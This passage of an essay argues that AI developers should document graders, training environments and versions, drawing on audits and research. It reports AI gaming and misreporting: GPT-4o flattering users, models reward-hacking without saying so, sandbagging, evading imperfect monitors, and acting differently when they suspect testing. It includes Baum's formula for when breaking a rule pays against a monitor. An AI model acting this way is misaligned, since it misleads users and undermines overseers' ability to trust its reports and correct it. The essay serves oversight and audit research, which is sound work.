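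The fresher data would have raised the model's score for timeliness. OpenAI was already training on feedback from the buttons, so a form that asked whether it trained on user data would probably have had the same answer before and after the update. None of the documentation requirements described earlier would have made OpenAI disclose the new signal or its weight.

### The tests that missed it

OpenAI ran its usual tests before the release. The automated tests of skills and personality generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured flattery, and a trial that measures whether users like a model will tend to favour one that flatters them.

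Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable numbers over these impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear from how people were using the model. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours. The company has since promised to test for flattery before each release and to treat behavioural problems as a reason to delay a release.

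OpenAI published its explanation voluntarily, after the harm was done. The programmer Simon Willison had criticised the first statement as thin, but he compared the second to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). The second statement is also more informative about a particular model's behaviour than any of the training-data summaries, though it contains almost nothing about where the data came from.

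### Training on written reasoning

Training can also change what a model writes in its reasoning before it answers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a result on this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small existing training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading) became 61% less frequent, while the share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

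### What the documentation would have to cover

To help with investigations like these, documentation would need to describe the training process as well as the data. That includes training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises a task during reinforcement learning. An environment might be, for example, a folder of faulty code and the tests that the repaired code must pass.

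| Entry | What to record | Why an auditor would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | what each one rewards or penalises, its weight, which part of the output it grades, its known biases | a new signal based on user approval is a reason to test for flattery |
| Training environments | the tasks, the tools the model could use, how a program decided that it had succeeded | a model may learn to pass the check without doing the task |
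| Order of stages | what the model trained on first, and what came later | AuditBench's models often confessed until later training taught them not to |
| Versions | dates and identifiers for the model, the graders and the system prompt | "GPT-4o" behaved differently on different days of the same week |

Between 23 and 30 April 2025, ChatGPT ran on the old version of GPT-4o, then the new version, then the new version with a changed system prompt, and then the old version again. An audit done on Friday 25 April would have been out of date by Wednesday 30 April, although the model's name had not changed. OpenAI admits that it included too little about the changes in its release notes.

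Developers publish a little about this part of training. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for example, lists the kinds of data used after pretraining and mentions "novel reinforcement learning techniques" for mathematics and multi-step reasoning. Its account of the training data gives no details of how Google graded the answers.

The missing details have already delayed outside researchers. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to repeat an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks then misbehaved in other settings. The researchers did not know the details of Anthropic's training environments or later training stages, so they could not tell whether the result applied to other models. They had to build their own version of the experiment before they could study the cause.

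Small details of a training setup can decide the outcome. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports an attempt to replicate a well-known paper's finding that training raised a model's reward without making its answers more accurate. When the researchers corrected faults in the original setup, the model stopped exploiting its grader and its accuracy rose to more than 70%. This was only one of the original paper's settings, but a record that listed only "reinforcement learning from human feedback" would have fitted both the faulty setup and the corrected one.

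The error rate of a grader can matter as much as its purpose. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses a model that earns a reward for finishing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule pays if

extra reward from breaking the rule > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose breaking the rule adds 0.5 to the expected reward and the penalty is 5. Training then favours breaking it whenever the monitor catches fewer than 10% of violations. A developer whose monitor catches 8% of violations and one whose monitor catches 30% could both truthfully write that they penalise unsafe behaviour, so an auditor would need to know the detection rate.

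Baum also argues that further training can make a model better at evading the monitor. A detection rate measured at the start of training might therefore be badly out of date by the end, which is another reason to record dates and versions.

Developers would object that graders are among their most valuable secrets. The objection has some force, and the EU already lets providers keep the details of their training methods confidential. But a regulator could see the record in private, and it would be much shorter than a record of the corpus. OpenAI could presumably have described its reward signals for GPT-4o in a few pages.

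A full record would still not have been enough to prevent the flattery. OpenAI's staff knew about the new signal and had already discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o, but released the update anyway. The record was most useful afterwards, when the company knew what behaviour to explain and could work out a likely cause within about a week.

### Testing the finished model instead

A sceptic could reply that testing the finished model is cheaper and more direct. A simple test for flattery would probably have caught the GPT-4o problem, and anyone with access to the model could have run it without knowing that thumbs-up ratings were used in training. The expert testers who noticed something odd did so by talking to the model.

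Testing has also worked in some controlled trials. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) mixed three models trained to sabotage Anthropic with two harmless ones. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. In experiments by Bricken and colleagues, a different agent held hundreds of conversations with each test model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person then had to review the conversations.

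The three saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, which made the test easier. AuditBench's results were much worse for models with the stronger training against confessing. In a 2025 experiment by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, mentioned by Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs in Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity that it sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. The signs were more common in test conversations than in real ones, and they became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The researchers can't know for certain what the model believed, but they would expect this pattern if the tool works.

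Baum thinks that safety training can produce this kind of difference. If a model can tell safety exercises from ordinary tasks, it may learn to follow the rules only in the exercises. Running more tests that resemble the exercises would then make the model look safer than it is. An auditor with a record of the training environments could see how the exercises differed from the ordinary tasks and write tests that resemble the ordinary tasks.
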